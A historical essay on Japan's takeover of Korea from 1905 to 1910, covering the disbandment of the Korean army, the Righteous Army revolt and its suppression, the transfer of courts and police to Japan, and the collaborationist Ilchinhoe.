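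The change is clearest in the police. In 1906 the Korean police force of about 3,400 included 667 Japanese, who served under the police adviser. In 1907 it included 1,513 Japanese out of about 3,750, or two in every five, and by 1909 the number of Japanese had reached 2,016. Part of the 1907 increase came from the transfer of Japanese consular police who were already in Korea. As officers of the Korean state, they gained authority over Koreans.

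Katayama notes that the memorandum also provided for disbanding the Korean army. Itō began doing so on 1 August, eight days after Yi signed.

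## The Korean army's disbandment and the Righteous Army war

The Korean army could not have defeated Japan's, but while it existed Japan risked a fight whenever it forced a demand on the court. In July 1907, Korean soldiers fired on Japanese police over Gojong's abdication. The army could guard a ruler or minister who refused to sign, so that Japan would have to use open force. It could also put down disorder, which gave Japan less excuse to keep troops in Korea. Without an army, the Korean government could still refuse Japan's demands, but it had no soldiers to back its refusal and needed Japanese help against any serious riot.

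In 1904 Saitō, the garrison army's first chief of staff, wanted to gradually reduce Korea's military strength. After the peace with Russia in 1905, Ōtani, then chief of staff, recommended leaving a rising by Korean irregulars alone for a while. He wrote that the rising had shown the Koreans that they "do not have the capacity to put down even a small partisan uprising", and he treated this as a reason to continue Japan's military administration.

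### The disbandment of 1 August 1907

In 1901 Korea's provincial forces alone had about 18,000 men. Japan reduced these forces and the capital guards after its victory over Russia, and the army's budget also shrank. About 3,000 Korean soldiers remained in Seoul in July 1907. JACAR's *Signing the third Korea-Japan Agreement* (1907) describes the army as already small when Japan dissolved it.

The order carried out part of the unpublished memorandum of 24 July and took the form of a decree in Sunjong's name. The British journalist McKenzie, who attended Sunjong's enthronement, quotes the decree in *The Tragedy of Korea* (1908). It described the army as mercenaries "unfit for the purposes of national defence", who were to make way for "the eventual formation of an efficient army". Korea still had no such army when Japan annexed it three years later. Yi Wan-yong, the prime minister, also had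 to ask Itō in writing for Japanese troops to prevent disturbances during the disbandment. Japan could then present any action against Korean soldiers as help that their own government had requested.

In *Disbanding the Korean Imperial Army*, the retired South Korean general Min writes that Hasegawa, the garrison commander, summoned the senior officers of the Seoul troops to his office on the morning of 1 August. The Korean army minister read them the decree and told them to assemble their men at the training ground by ten o'clock. Japanese troops surrounded and watched the officers. According to McKenzie, the soldiers were to come unarmed and receive a gratuity, while the Japanese secured the weapons left in the barracks.

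Major Pak Sŭng-hwan, whose battalion McKenzie considered the best in the army, went back to his barracks and killed himself. His men attacked their Japanese instructors, broke into the ammunition room and fired from the windows at every Japanese they saw. Japanese infantry brought a machine gun against the front of the building, and at noon other troops ended the fight with a bayonet charge from behind. About 1,200 Koreans had fought some 1,100 Japanese. According to a University of Central Arkansas summary of the conflict, 68 Korean and four Japanese soldiers were killed. The Japanese took 516 prisoners. McKenzie thought the Japanese soldiers treated the wounded well, but that night gangs of Japanese civilians murdered Koreans they suspected of being rebels, until the Residency-General stopped them.

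Outside Seoul, Japan had less control over disarming the soldiers. The garrison at Wonju, in the hills to the east, mutinied on 5 August, and soldiers on Ganghwa Island, west of the capital, followed a few days later. Min Kŭng-ho led the Wonju men into the countryside, where they joined a revolt that had begun before the disbandment.

### The Righteous Armies

"Righteous Army" was an old Korean name for a force that people raised without a government order to resist an invader. In May 1906 Min Chong-sik seized the western town of Hongsŏng, and in June the Confucian scholar Ch'oe Ik-hyŏn led a rising at Sunch'ang in the south-west. The garrison army and the Kempeitai put down both. Other leaders came from much lower in society. Sin Tol-sŏk, an uneducated peasant, commanded more than 3,000 men. According to *List of Wars*, an online catalogue of conflicts, his followers included former soldiers,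 fishermen, miners, merchants and tiger hunters.

After the disbandment the revolt spread quickly. By the first week of September 1907 it covered the eastern provinces from near Busan to north of Seoul. The former soldiers brought military training and some rifles, and some of them were used to giving orders. In the mountains 80 or 90 miles east of the capital they fought alongside tiger hunters, who were excellent shots but carried old muzzle-loading guns they could fire only once in an attack. The bands signalled to each other from mountain tops and struck where the Japanese had left few men.

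The Righteous Army fighters remained badly armed. McKenzie, who travelled through the area that month, met six of them at Yanggeun, east of Seoul. They carried five kinds of gun, all rusty, including one he thought fit for a boy of ten. Three of the men were labourers, and the one acting as sergeant was a young soldier. An officer explained that in each place a rich man secretly gave money to one or two open rebels, who gathered followers. The bands were only loosely connected. A district commander then offered McKenzie up to $10,000 to buy guns abroad, but he refused.

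This commander had gone home for a day on family business, and while he was away a subordinate started a battle against orders. The fighters told McKenzie that 200 of them had retreated from 40 Japanese after killing four. Villagers at the scene said there had been about 20 Japanese, one of whom had a flesh wound in the arm. The former soldiers made the Righteous Armies harder to suppress but could not turn them into an army that could hold ground.

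Yi In-yŏng nevertheless tried to unite the bands and take Seoul. He gathered about 10,000 men late in 1907. Only an advance party came within 12 kilometres of the city, in January 1908, although *List of Wars* describes the force as coming that close before a Japanese counter-offensive drove it back. Yi gave up his command that month to mourn his father, and the bands went back to fighting separately.

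### The claim to be lawful belligerents

Yi had also appealed to the foreign consulates in Seoul to recognise the Righteous Armies as lawful belligerents. Killing enemy soldiers in battle is not murder for a lawful belligerent, who becomes a prisoner of war if captured, whereas a rebel is a criminal under his own country's law and may be executed by his government. The Hague regulations on land warfare gave belligerent rights to volunteer forces that had a responsible commander, wore a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carried their arms openly and obeyed the laws of war.

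The Righteous Armies had commanders and usually carried their guns openly, but most of the men McKenzie met wore ordinary clothes. He printed one proclamation in which Koreans planned to enter Seoul disguised as beggars and merchants and kill all the Japanese, which would have broken the laws of war.

A greater difficulty was that the Hague rules applied to wars between states, and Korea's government was not at war with Japan. Hasegawa relied on this in a public notice. He claimed that the Korean emperor himself had ordered him to stamp out the insurrection, and described the fighters as law-breakers who opposed "their Sovereign's wishes". The fighters saw themselves as the loyal side and Yi Wan-yong as the rebel. Their claim was much stronger if Japan had forced Gojong from the throne unlawfully, since Sunjong's government could not then have invited Japanese troops on Korea's behalf. But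 no foreign government recognised them. An Chung-gŭn, who killed Itō in October 1909, later claimed to be a prisoner of war on the same ground.

### Burned villages and McKenzie's journey

Japan normally kept one division in Korea. It sent an infantry brigade in July 1907, a cavalry regiment in October and two infantry regiments in May 1908. *List of Wars* and the University of Central Arkansas both put the force that fought the revolt at about 20,000 men. These troops had trouble finding an enemy who disappeared into the hills and looked like any other villager. The Japanese army therefore split into small posts, where discipline suffered, and Japan came to rely more on the Kempeitai. In November 1907 the garrison also took 250 men from the palace guard, which was all that remained of the Korean army, and used many of them as spies and interpreters against the revolt.

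In his notice, Hasegawa offered a pardon to rebels who surrendered and a reward to informers. He also held whole villages responsible if any of their people joined the rebels, sheltered them or hid weapons. Japan had held villages responsible for damage to railway and telegraph lines since 1904, but it now often burned villages as punishment.

The Residency-General refused McKenzie a passport for the interior, so he went without one. He had admired the discipline of the Japanese army he accompanied during the war with Russia, and at first he doubted what refugees told him. Near Icheon, south-east of Seoul, he found a village of 70 or 80 houses in ashes. The villagers said rebels from the eastern hills had torn down telegraph poles nearby, and Japanese soldiers had then burned their village and seven others for failing to stop them. One soldier shot an old man who had clung to his foot and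 begged him to spare his house.

On the road to Chungju, McKenzie found nearly half the villages destroyed, and between Chungju and Jecheon about four-fifths. Jecheon had been a prosperous town of 2,000 to 3,000 people. After rebels attacked a small Japanese detachment there, Japanese reinforcements retook the town and burned all of it except the magistrate's office and an image of Buddha. McKenzie estimated that between 10,000 and 20,000 people in this small district had fled to the hills. Some feared rape, which he judged to be uncommon and limited to certain units.

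Villagers near Yanggeun told him that Japanese soldiers had bayoneted two wounded and unarmed rebels to death. He heard similar accounts elsewhere and concluded that in many fights the Japanese systematically killed the wounded and anyone who surrendered.

McKenzie saw the burned villages and photographed some of them, so that part of his account is hard to dispute. He relied mostly on villagers' accounts for the killings. Their description of the fight near Yanggeun is credible because it was so unflattering to the rebels. However, McKenzie covered only one region in one month. Hasegawa's notice confirms that collective punishment was official policy. In October, Hasegawa wrote to Terauchi about recent rampages by soldiers at P'yŏngyang and Ŭiju in the north, which he blamed on spreading one regiment over 50 or 60 places.

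### Clashes and casualties

The garrison army's record of the campaign counts clashes with the Righteous Armies from October 1907, two months after the disbandment.

| Quarter | Garrison army | Kempeitai | Korean police | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 1907 | 223 | 10 | 4 | 237 |
| Jan–Mar 1908 | 318 | 5 | 5 | 328 |
| Apr–Jun 1908 | 358 | 82 | 27 | 467 |
| Jul–Sep 1908 | 257 | 98 | 14 | 369 |
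| Oct–Dec 1908 | 83 | 190 | 14 | 287 |
| Jan–Mar 1909 | 68 | 166 | 16 | 250 |
| Apr–Jun 1909 | 87 | 243 | 13 | 343 |
| Jul–Sep 1909 | 70 | 140 | 3 | 213 |
| Oct–Dec 1909 | 66 | 26 | 0 | 92 |
| Jan–Mar 1910 | 6 | 46 | 3 | 55 |
| Apr–Jun 1910 | 2 | 48 | 0 | 50 |
| Jul–Sep 1910 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 24 |
| Oct–Dec 1910 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 18 |

Clashes peaked several months after the failed advance on Seoul, so the defeat of the largest Korean force did not end the war. From the last quarter of 1908, the Kempeitai did most of the fighting. The number of clashes fell steeply at the end of 1909, after a Japanese sweep through the south-west that autumn. The table counts only what Japanese units decided to report as clashes, and it does not show how many men fought.

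According to Lone, who cites the historian Ōe Shinobu, the Japanese killed 11,562 insurgents and captured 1,417 in 1908. There were 1,451 recorded clashes that year, so an average of about eight insurgents were killed and one captured per clash. A British dispatch from December 1908 gives slightly different figures. In Seoul on 1 August 1907, by contrast, the Japanese took more than seven prisoners for every Korean soldier they killed.

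Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. Soldiers trapped in a barracks have to surrender or die, while guerrillas can escape and carry off their wounded, as the rebels at Yanggeun did. Men who gave themselves up under Hasegawa's pardon may also not have been counted as captured. But escapes don't explain why there were so many dead. The figures fit McKenzie's report that troops killed prisoners and wounded men, and they may also include villagers whom soldiers shot on suspicion and then counted as insurgents.

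An official Japanese statement in Papers Past's *Korean Insurgents* (1908) gives 12,916 Koreans and 169 Japanese killed from July 1907 to August 1908, or about 76 Koreans for each Japanese. The University of Central Arkansas puts the dead by 1912 at more than 17,000 Koreans and 150 Japanese. The Japanese total cannot have fallen after 1908, so either the two counts cover different groups of people or one of them is wrong. *List of Wars* also gives more than 17,000 Korean dead, and adds more than 37,000 wounded. The figure for the wounded is doubtful because Japanese reports of many fights mentioned no Korean wounded. The total of 17,000 dead is plausible, but it depends on the Japanese army's own counts, and nobody knows how many of the dead had been fighting.

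### How revolt and control fed each other

The disbandment strengthened the revolt. It left trained soldiers unemployed and aggrieved, and some in the provinces still had their rifles. Japanese reprisals then brought in people who had taken no part. McKenzie wrote that house-burning in one province had "increased the rebel forces" and turned hundreds of quiet families into rebels. In 1908 Itō's government approved a plan to recruit Koreans as Kempeitai auxiliaries, partly to give unemployed soldiers work.

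The revolt gave Japan reasons for tighter control. In November 1907 Yi Wan-yong asked for the Kempeitai's help with Korean police work. In May 1908 the Korean government agreed to put its police under the Japanese garrison commander for the campaign against the rebels, and the next month it replaced many provincial governors with men friendlier to Japan. Two years earlier, Itō had wanted the police to take over from soldiers. Without an army, Korea's ministers now had no other force to use against the rebels.

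The revolt obstructed Japanese rule. Many Koreans refused to serve as county magistrates, and rebels demanded money from the township heads whom Japan was trying to win over. Local defence bands, which the interior ministry began organising in November 1907, had stopped working by the end of 1908. Itō admitted that he could not merge counties or make other large changes to local government until the country was calm. The revolt made his plan to govern quietly through Korean officials much less workable, though it never threatened to drive Japan out.

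The Japanese cabinet adopted annexation as its policy in July 1909, when clashes were well below their 1908 peak, and carried it out thirteen months later, when they had almost stopped, so ending the revolt was probably not its only motive. The fighting may have delayed annexation, because Sone, Itō's successor, feared that moving quickly would provoke more violence. His opponents could then cite the relative calm of 1910 as a reason to go ahead.

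The revolt therefore explains the growth of Japan's forces better than it explains the annexation. Those forces did not shrink as the fighting died down. Kim's *The Japanese Military and Regular Police's Placement and Suppression* regards the Kempeitai, which had fought the Righteous Armies, as a foundation of Japan's later military rule. In June 1910 Japan took over the Korean police as well, although only 50 clashes occurred nationwide that quarter.

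## The transfer of courts, prisons and police

Japan took over Korea's courts and prisons in 1909, and its police in 1910, by delegation, meaning that Korea formally handed over the work and kept only the title to it. Under the 1907 agreement, Japanese had entered the Korean ministries and police as Korean officials, so Korean ministers could still give them orders, at least in theory. After delegation, officials of Japan did the work, and Korean ministers could not give them orders.

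### Police advisers, 1905–1907

Japan first put an adviser in the Korean police in December 1894. The Korean government dismissed him in February 1896, after Gojong's flight to the Russian legation, and none of the Russian, French and British advisers who followed stayed long. In December 1904, eleven months before the 1905 treaty, Hayashi Gonsuke, Japan's minister in Seoul, proposed to Komura that Japan try again. He wanted an experienced Japanese officer at police headquarters in Seoul, and a Japanese supervisor with several policemen in each of the thirteen governors' offices. He described this as a way to "gradually take over the authority of the Korean police", but he had no timetable for doing so.

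Maruyama Shigetoshi, a section chief in the Tokyo police, took the post in February 1905. Korean ministers had to take Megata's counsel on finance, but Maruyama's contract required them to get his consent before carrying out "any business related to police affairs". This gave him, on paper, a veto over Korean policing more than two years before the Resident-General had one over Korean laws.

In practice he had too few men to use it outside the capital. He put a Japanese captain in each of Seoul's five police stations and began working to control the palace police, partly to cut Gojong off from the Righteous Armies. Two rounds of dismissals reduced the Korean patrolmen from 1,523 to 750. Sin T'ae-hyu, the Korean police commissioner, resigned four months after the advisers arrived but kept sending instructions to the station chiefs from his home.

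In June 1906 Itō took direct command of the advisers, who until then had answered to their employers in Japan. Expansions that month and in July 1907 added about 1,200 Japanese and more than 1,000 Koreans, after which the police had about 450 stations, one or two in each county. The advisers opened their branches beside the Korean stations, often in the same building. Korean critics complained that the new Korean supervisors needed no qualification except knowledge of Japanese.

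The police also took on work beyond policing. The Korean police bureau later listed the "excessively many" duties its men had performed in these years, including forestry, civil engineering, inspecting weights and measures, collecting taxes and helping in the prisons. Japan gave the police these jobs because it had few other officials in the countryside.

### Japanese officers in the Korean police

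The 1907 agreement abolished the advisers' posts and moved the advisers into the Korean police. Maruyama became head of the Seoul police in August. Matsui Shigeru, until then the Japanese Resident at Busan, became head of the national police bureau in the interior ministry. From January 1908 he could give orders to the provincial police without going through the governors. The governors regained authority over the police that July, after the Residency-General had ensured that many governors were sympathetic to Japan.

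| Year | Japanese in the Korean police | Koreans in the Korean police | Japanese in the Kempeitai | Korean Kempeitai auxiliaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | none | 2,250 | 311 | none |
| 1905 | 109 | 1,728 | 318 | none |
| 1906 | 667 | 2,737 | 284 | none |
| 1907 | 1,513 | 2,242 | 797 | none |
| 1908 | 1,656 | 2,731 | 2,398 | 4,234 |
| 1909 | 2,016 | 3,299 | 2,431 | 4,392 |

The number of Koreans in the police also grew, and in 1909 they still made up 62 per cent of the force. The proportion in the Kempeitai was 64 per cent. Japan therefore policed Korea mostly with Koreans, under Japanese officers. The Kempeitai grew from 284 men in 1906 to 6,632 in 1908. Auxiliaries accounted for much of this growth, but the number of Japanese gendarmes also rose more than eightfold.

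### Civil police or Kempeitai

Itō wanted civil police to keep order, but the army wanted the Kempeitai to do it. Hasegawa, the garrison commander, had advised Itō in November 1905 to give the Kempeitai all police powers for a transitional period. Itō instead cut the Kempeitai and expanded the police, because a Korean force with Japanese officers would attract less foreign criticism than open military rule.

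The Righteous Army war upset this plan. The civil police were too few and too lightly armed to fight the rebels, and regular soldiers lacked discipline in small posts. The gendarmes of the Kempeitai were soldiers trained to work in small groups, so they could hold a village post for months. In the autumn of 1907 the army stopped sending more regular troops for a time and enlarged the Kempeitai. Part of the money came from the more than 400,000 yen a year that Japan saved when Korea took the Residency-General's policemen into its force that November.

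Akashi Motojirō, a major general whom Terauchi had recommended, took command of the Kempeitai in October 1907. An imperial ordinance issued at about the same time made public order its main duty in Korea. Akashi told Matsui that the Korean police would naturally have to obey the Kempeitai, since Korea was under Japan's protection. Matsui doubted that a Japanese ordinance could put another country's police under Japanese command. He was right, for the same reason that the Residency-General's regulations of 1905 could not enlarge the 1905 treaty. But the objection no longer applied once the Korean government itself agreed, in May 1908, to place its police under the garrison commander for the campaign against the rebels. This was joint command rather than delegation. The policemen remained Korean officials, and officers of the army, the Kempeitai and the police met daily at army headquarters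 to share information about the rebels.

Akashi also prevailed over Matsui, who wanted the Korean auxiliaries to join the civil police. The Korean government was to pay for these men. Akashi had toured Taiwan and French Indochina in 1896 and seen how colonial powers used local soldiers, and he thought it dangerous to recruit so many Koreans without gendarmes to watch them. Itō sided with him, largely because it would have been expensive to bring enough police inspectors from Japan to supervise the auxiliaries. Between June and August 1908, the number of places with a Kempeitai post rose from just over 200 to 453, about as many as the civil police had.

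Itō still tried to limit what the Kempeitai did. In July 1908, on his instructions, Akashi and the Japanese vice-minister of the interior agreed that the Kempeitai would deal with rebellion, offences against the state and robber bands, and the police with everything else. One article, however, let the Kempeitai command the police whenever its own duties required it. Matsui, who had not taken part in the talks, wrote to Itō in alarm when he learned of this article. Akashi was also dissatisfied, because he wanted to take command whenever he thought the two forces needed to act together.

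By then Akashi wanted the Kempeitai to do more than defeat the rebels. He wanted small groups of gendarmes in every village to keep order, help collect taxes, enforce new laws and promote Japanese settlement. Itō had meant to leave Korean officials in place in the provinces and gradually give their powers to Japanese or to Koreans friendly to Japan. He had accepted the use of the Kempeitai to put down the revolt, but the posts he gave Akashi also allowed Akashi to carry out a different policy.

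### The police transfer of June 1910

Itō's successor, Sone, accepted a larger Kempeitai while the fighting lasted, but told a newspaper in December 1909 that iron-handed military rule "should be strictly temporary". Japan recalled him in January 1910, and army officers in Korea complained about him to Terauchi. Akashi, who had given up command of the Kempeitai in July 1909 but was still the garrison's chief of staff, wrote that two police forces doing the same work were wasteful and encouraged rivalry among junior officers. The criticism was fair, but it was no reason for the military police to absorb the civilian police rather than the reverse. Matsui's staff studied the police in British-occupied Egypt and in February submitted a paper opposing military command, but neither Sone nor Terauchi acted on it.

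The plan Terauchi adopted probably came from Akiyama Masanosuke, the lawyer who had recommended Egypt and Tunisia as models in 1904 and who was now his aide. In May 1910 Akiyama proposed that the head of the Kempeitai should also head the civil police, at least until order returned. Akashi resumed command of the Kempeitai on 15 June and reached Seoul on 20 June with the documents already drafted. The Korean cabinet unanimously approved them on 24 June. Pak Che-sun, who had signed the 1905 treaty as foreign minister and was now acting prime minister, exchanged a memorandum with Terauchi that entrusted police affairs to Japan "until Korea's police system is deemed complete". Korea would keep paying for the police for the time being.

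Five days later a Japanese ordinance created the new organisation. Akashi became head of all policing in Korea, and in each province the Kempeitai commander replaced the Japanese civilian police chief. Only three of the thirteen new commanders were already serving with the Kempeitai in Korea. Six came from other branches of the army and four from Kempeitai units in Japan. About half of the senior Japanese civil police officers, including Matsui, went home.

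Little fighting remained by June 1910, but the Kempeitai described the transfer of police authority and the merger of the two forces in its own records as "prerequisites" for annexation. Terauchi wanted a single command in place before he sought annexation. Japan sent 1,000 extra gendarmes that summer, 300 of them to Seoul.

### From magistrates' courts to Japanese judges

Itō, like Korean reformers before him, thought it fundamentally wrong for governors and county magistrates to hold trials. But Japanese police advisers began taking part in trials long before Korea had separate judges. In April 1906 Yi Ha-yŏng, the justice minister, told Itō's reform council of complaints from across the country that Japanese policemen were interfering in governors' trials and handing down unfair judgments. In July an advisers' branch in the north-west reported that governors now had to work with its representative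 on every civil and criminal suit.

Korea had hired a group of Japanese judicial officers. In January 1907 Itō instructed them to take "real control over judicial matters", even if for the time being they had to issue judgments in the governors' names. A Korean who lost a case would have seen a governor's name on the decision and been unable to tell whether a Japanese official had made it, or whom to hold responsible.

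In June 1907, a month before that year's agreement, Itō told the Korean cabinet that governors and magistrates must also stop investigating crimes. The police were to take over investigation and "all the work of the prosecution". This was an improvement because the person judging a case no longer investigated it. But the police, increasingly run by Japanese officers, now both investigated crimes and decided whether to prosecute the people they arrested, even those arrested by mistake.

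The agreements of July 1907 gave Japanese the senior posts in the new courts but, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database, did not transfer the courts to Japan. Itō's policy was to let Korea draw up its own legal codes and reform its own judiciary. Tokyo abandoned this policy around the time he resigned in June 1909.

### The memorandum of 12 July 1909

Itō returned to Seoul in July 1909, officially to take leave of Sunjong. *Notes from Japan*, a column by the Tokyo correspondent of the *Hongkong Weekly Press*, reports that he and Sone met Yi Wan-yong, the prime minister, and Pak Che-sun, then interior minister, shortly after a garden party given by the Residency-General on 10 July. Itō and Sone asked the ministers to consent to the transfer of Korea's system of justice to Japan and the abolition of its army ministry, which had had almost no army to run since 1907.

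Yi and Pak said they had to consult their colleagues. The cabinet met that evening and the next day, and the ministers of war, justice and education strongly opposed the proposals. Unable to agree, the ministers decided to resign. But when Yi and Pak reported this to Sone on Sunday, he explained why Japan thought the measures necessary and asked them to reconsider. They gave way, and Yi signed on Monday evening.

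The correspondent was writing from Tokyo four days later and relied on what others told him, so he may have some details wrong. But he thought the changes were "doubtless for the good of the country" and objected only to how Japan had obtained them, which makes his account of the pressure more credible. He reported wild rumours and great uneasiness in Seoul, where the Japanese were keeping a close watch.

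A collective resignation would once have been a serious threat, since Japan needed Korean ministers to sign agreements. By 1909 the threat was weaker, because Sone could veto new ministers until he had a cabinet that would accept his terms. A resignation would have embarrassed him and delayed the transfer, but it would not have given Korea a government free to refuse.

Japan informed other governments once the agreement was signed. The first document listed in the Office of the Historian's *Administration of affairs in Korea* (1909) is a memorandum that the Japanese ambassador left at the State Department on 17 July. The transfer took effect on 1 November.

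Under the memorandum, Korea handed over its justice and prisons only until both were recognised as complete. The memorandum did not define a complete court system, for example by requiring a published code or a certain number of trained Korean judges, and it did not specify who would decide. Only Japan could end the arrangement, because the 1907 agreement required the Korean government to get the Resident-General's prior assent for important measures of administration, and taking back the courts would have been one.

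The 1905 treaty had the same defect, but it left the Korean government with functions that it could try to improve. Under the delegations of 1909 and 1910, the government had to wait for the completion of courts, prisons and a police force that it no longer ran. If they improved, Japan could take this as proof that its own administration worked and that Korea should not interfere with it, and if they did not, they were plainly incomplete. A Korean minister could therefore point to no result that would have obliged Japan to return them.

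### Consular jurisdiction

Japan also had a diplomatic reason for wanting control of the courts. Korea's treaties with the Western powers gave their consuls jurisdiction over their own citizens, so an American accused of theft in Seoul went before an American consul under American law. The powers defended this system, known as consular jurisdiction, by saying that they could not trust local courts. Japan had been subject to the same system until 1899, and had persuaded the powers to give it up partly by adopting Western-style codes and courts.

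In the 1905 treaty, translated in Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty between Japan and Corea* (1909), Japan had promised to carry out Korea's existing treaties, so it had to respect these rights. The consular courts kept foreign residents outside the control of Japan's Residency-General. To end this, Japan needed to offer the powers courts they would trust with their own citizens, and they were unlikely to trust a county magistrate.

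Control of Korea's foreign relations gave Japan a more direct reason to take over the courts than the general argument that Korea needed reform. Japan was responsible for Korea's treaties, which provided for foreign courts in Korea, and the state of Korean justice was the usual reason given for keeping those courts. But this does not justify everything Japan took over. Egypt had had mixed courts of foreign and Egyptian judges since 1876 for civil cases that involved foreigners. Japan could have proposed something similar in Korea and left disputes between Koreans to Korean judges. It also took over the prisons, though few foreigners were likely to be held in them.

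In a letter of October 1909, published by the U.S. Department of State, the Japanese chargé d'affaires assured Washington that the transfer would "not affect the jurisdiction reserved to the powers". He added that Japan confidently hoped the powers would find in the reforms "all the essential guaranties of good judicial administration". Japan was thus preparing to ask the powers to close their consular courts, though it had not yet done so.

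The new courts had operated for less than ten months when annexation ended Korea's treaties and brought foreigners under Japanese jurisdiction, so it is impossible to tell whether foreign governments would have accepted the courts on their merits. The American ambassador's sour remark about Japanese law and justice in October 1910 suggests that his government, at least, was not convinced.

### What Korea still governed in July 1910

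In July 1910 Korea still had an emperor, a cabinet, a treasury and a civil administration. It could pass laws and set budgets if the Resident-General agreed. The ministries for internal affairs, finance, education, and agriculture and industry still issued orders under Korean names, but Japanese vice-ministers ran their daily business. Provincial governors and county magistrates remained in office, but the magistrates had lost the power to tax, investigate and try the people in their counties. The courts, prisons and police were still legally functions of the Korean state, and Japan carried them out on its behalf.

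It is doubtful how much of this Koreans controlled. Most of the senior Japanese officials who held Korean posts that summer kept their jobs in the colonial government after August. The police were the main exception, because Terauchi had already replaced their commanders. In most of the central administration, annexation changed the officials and their work less than it changed which state employed them.

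Korean officials probably had the most freedom in the countryside, in matters too small or local for the Japanese to supervise. Since October 1906, Japan had tried to build a network of friendly township heads from among the larger landowners, but many village leaders were reluctant to serve. The Kempeitai was already preparing to fill this gap. In June 1910 its headquarters in Korea issued a handbook for gendarmes on Korean kinship, landholding, religion and village customs. Superiors told new arrivals that it was "grossly mistaken" to think their only duty was to fight insurgents. Around the time of annexation, gendarmes had almost thirty kinds of duties, including repairing roads, explaining taxes and promoting the Japanese language.

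## Korean collaborators and the petition for union

Japan controlled Korea largely through Koreans, whose collaboration took very different forms. Some ministers signed agreements under pressure, as Pak Che-sun did in 1905 after telling Itō that he disagreed with the treaty. Other Koreans worked under Japanese direction as officials, policemen or Kempeitai auxiliaries. The Ilchinhoe, a mass organisation founded in 1904 and the largest political group in the country, campaigned openly for union with Japan and asked for it in December 1909.

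The collaborators' actions differ as evidence of Korean consent. A minister's signature could bind Korea if the agreement was valid, but a policeman's service showed only that he had taken the job. The Ilchinhoe's petition was only a request, and the group had no authority to give Korea away, but Japan could cite the petition as evidence that Koreans wanted union.

### Origins and wartime labour

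The Ilchinhoe grew out of two groups. Educated men in Seoul formed the first in August 1904 with the encouragement of Song Pyŏng-jun. Song had gone to Japan under orders to kill an exiled Korean reformer, failed, and stayed as an exile himself. He returned during the war with Russia as an interpreter for the Japanese army. Yi Yong-gu, who had led Donghak peasants against Japanese troops ten years earlier, founded the second group, the Chinbohoe, in October at the request of Son Pyŏng-hŭi, the head of the Donghak religion. The two groups merged in December, which gave the Seoul reformers a following across the country. According to Tokuma's survey of research on the movement, *일진회와 그 연구사에 대하여* (2024), members of both groups cut their hair short, which the Chinbohoe did to show that Donghak was no longer anti-Japanese.

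The Seoul group's platform called for respect for the imperial house, protection of people's lives and property, better administration, and reform of the army and finances. None of these aims required Japanese rule. The Korean government suppressed both groups harshly, which gave their members a reason to look for a foreign protector. The historian Hayashi Yūsuke attributes the Donghak followers' change of side to a new view of Japan and does not treat it as a betrayal of their beliefs.

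The Ilchinhoe helped Japan during the war. The Japanese army was short of labour for a military railway from Seoul to Sinuiju because local people resented being forced to build it. Between October 1904 and September 1905 the Ilchinhoe supplied 130,000 labourers for the line. It also sent more than 110,000 people to carry supplies and scout for the army in the north. They received very low wages, which the organisation donated to Japan's war funds. Many people were probably counted more than once, since the two totals together exceed some estimates of the whole membership.

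The Ilchinhoe claimed more than a million members. Korea had about 6.9 million males in 1904, including children, so if nearly all the members were men, the claim would mean that about one male in seven belonged. Tokuma puts the membership at 100,000 or more, and Chandra's review of *Populist Collaborators* gives a range of 100,000 to 500,000. Even with 100,000 members, it was far larger than any other Korean association of the time. It was strongest in the north-west and weaker in much of the south. Some members had joined for religious reasons and others because they hoped for a government post, so the size of the membership is not a measure of how many Koreans wanted union with Japan.

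### Tax protests

The Ilchinhoe won much of its support by opposing officials and taxes. It refused to pay miscellaneous taxes to the imperial household, took up disputes over rents on state land, and sent 208 written protests to government offices between 1904 and 1909. In some areas its branches collected taxes themselves and spent part of the money on schools. Chandra compares the Ilchinhoe in those areas to a small state within the state.

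Moon (2013), in *Populist Collaborators*, treats this activity as the centre of the movement. She describes the Ilchinhoe as populist reformers who claimed to represent ordinary people against the monarchy and its officials. According to Stanford University's summary of her argument, they were willing to sacrifice the monarchy's sovereignty to secure the people's rights and equality. They wanted to control local tax administration, which made them enemies among Korean officials and eventually among the Japanese, who wanted it for themselves.

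Suh (2016), in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe 一進会 Studies*, a review of Moon's book, doubts that the Ilchinhoe's members were acting for the people. Some used tenants' complaints against the supervisors of state land to take the supervisors' jobs. The tax refusals also reduced Gojong's income, which the Residency-General soon tried to do as well. Suh concludes that the protests helped Japan annex Korea, regardless of how the protesters described them.

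Both accounts can be right about the tax protests, because farmers could benefit from a campaign that also weakened Gojong. Suh's evidence about the supervisors' jobs weakens Moon's view more, since the members who took those jobs had only replaced the people they complained about. But Suh also says the refusals began before the Residency-General turned to the household's finances, so they are poor evidence that Japan was directing the movement.

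### Uchida Ryōhei and Japanese support

On 6 November 1905, eleven days before the protectorate treaty, the Ilchinhoe declared its support for a Japanese protectorate. The declaration and the misconduct of local members made the organisation widely hated. Son Pyŏng-hŭi proposed closing the provincial branches, but Yi Yong-gu refused because he feared the government would then crush what remained. In September 1906 Son expelled most of the Ilchinhoe's leaders from his church, and many believers probably left with him. The organisation was also short of money, and in August the authorities had arrested Song for hiding a man suspected of misusing the imperial seal.

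Uchida Ryōhei came to the Ilchinhoe's rescue. He led the Kokuryūkai, a Japanese nationalist society that wanted expansion on the mainland, and worked for the Residency-General. Itō had him investigate the Ilchinhoe. In October 1906 Song was freed, and Uchida became the group's adviser. From January 1907 the Residency-General paid the group 2,000 yen a month for six months, and in May Uchida obtained another 100,000 yen for it from the Japanese army's secret funds.

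Itō needed Koreans who would support Yi Wan-yong's unpopular cabinet, so he made Song its minister of agriculture, commerce and industry. In 1907 Ilchinhoe members also obtained four of the thirteen provincial governorships and sixteen county magistracies, compared with a single magistracy two years earlier.

Itō's relationship with the Ilchinhoe soon soured. In August 1907 he agreed to give it 500,000 yen to move into business, but at first paid only 100,000. Uchida wanted annexation and thought Itō too cautious, so in 1908 he planned to use Song's resignation to force Itō out. Itō kept Song by promoting him to interior minister, although Japanese vice-ministers now held most of the power in the ministries. By then Itō also believed that the behaviour of local Ilchinhoe members was provoking the Righteous Armies. He let Song resign in February 1909 and gave up on the organisation.

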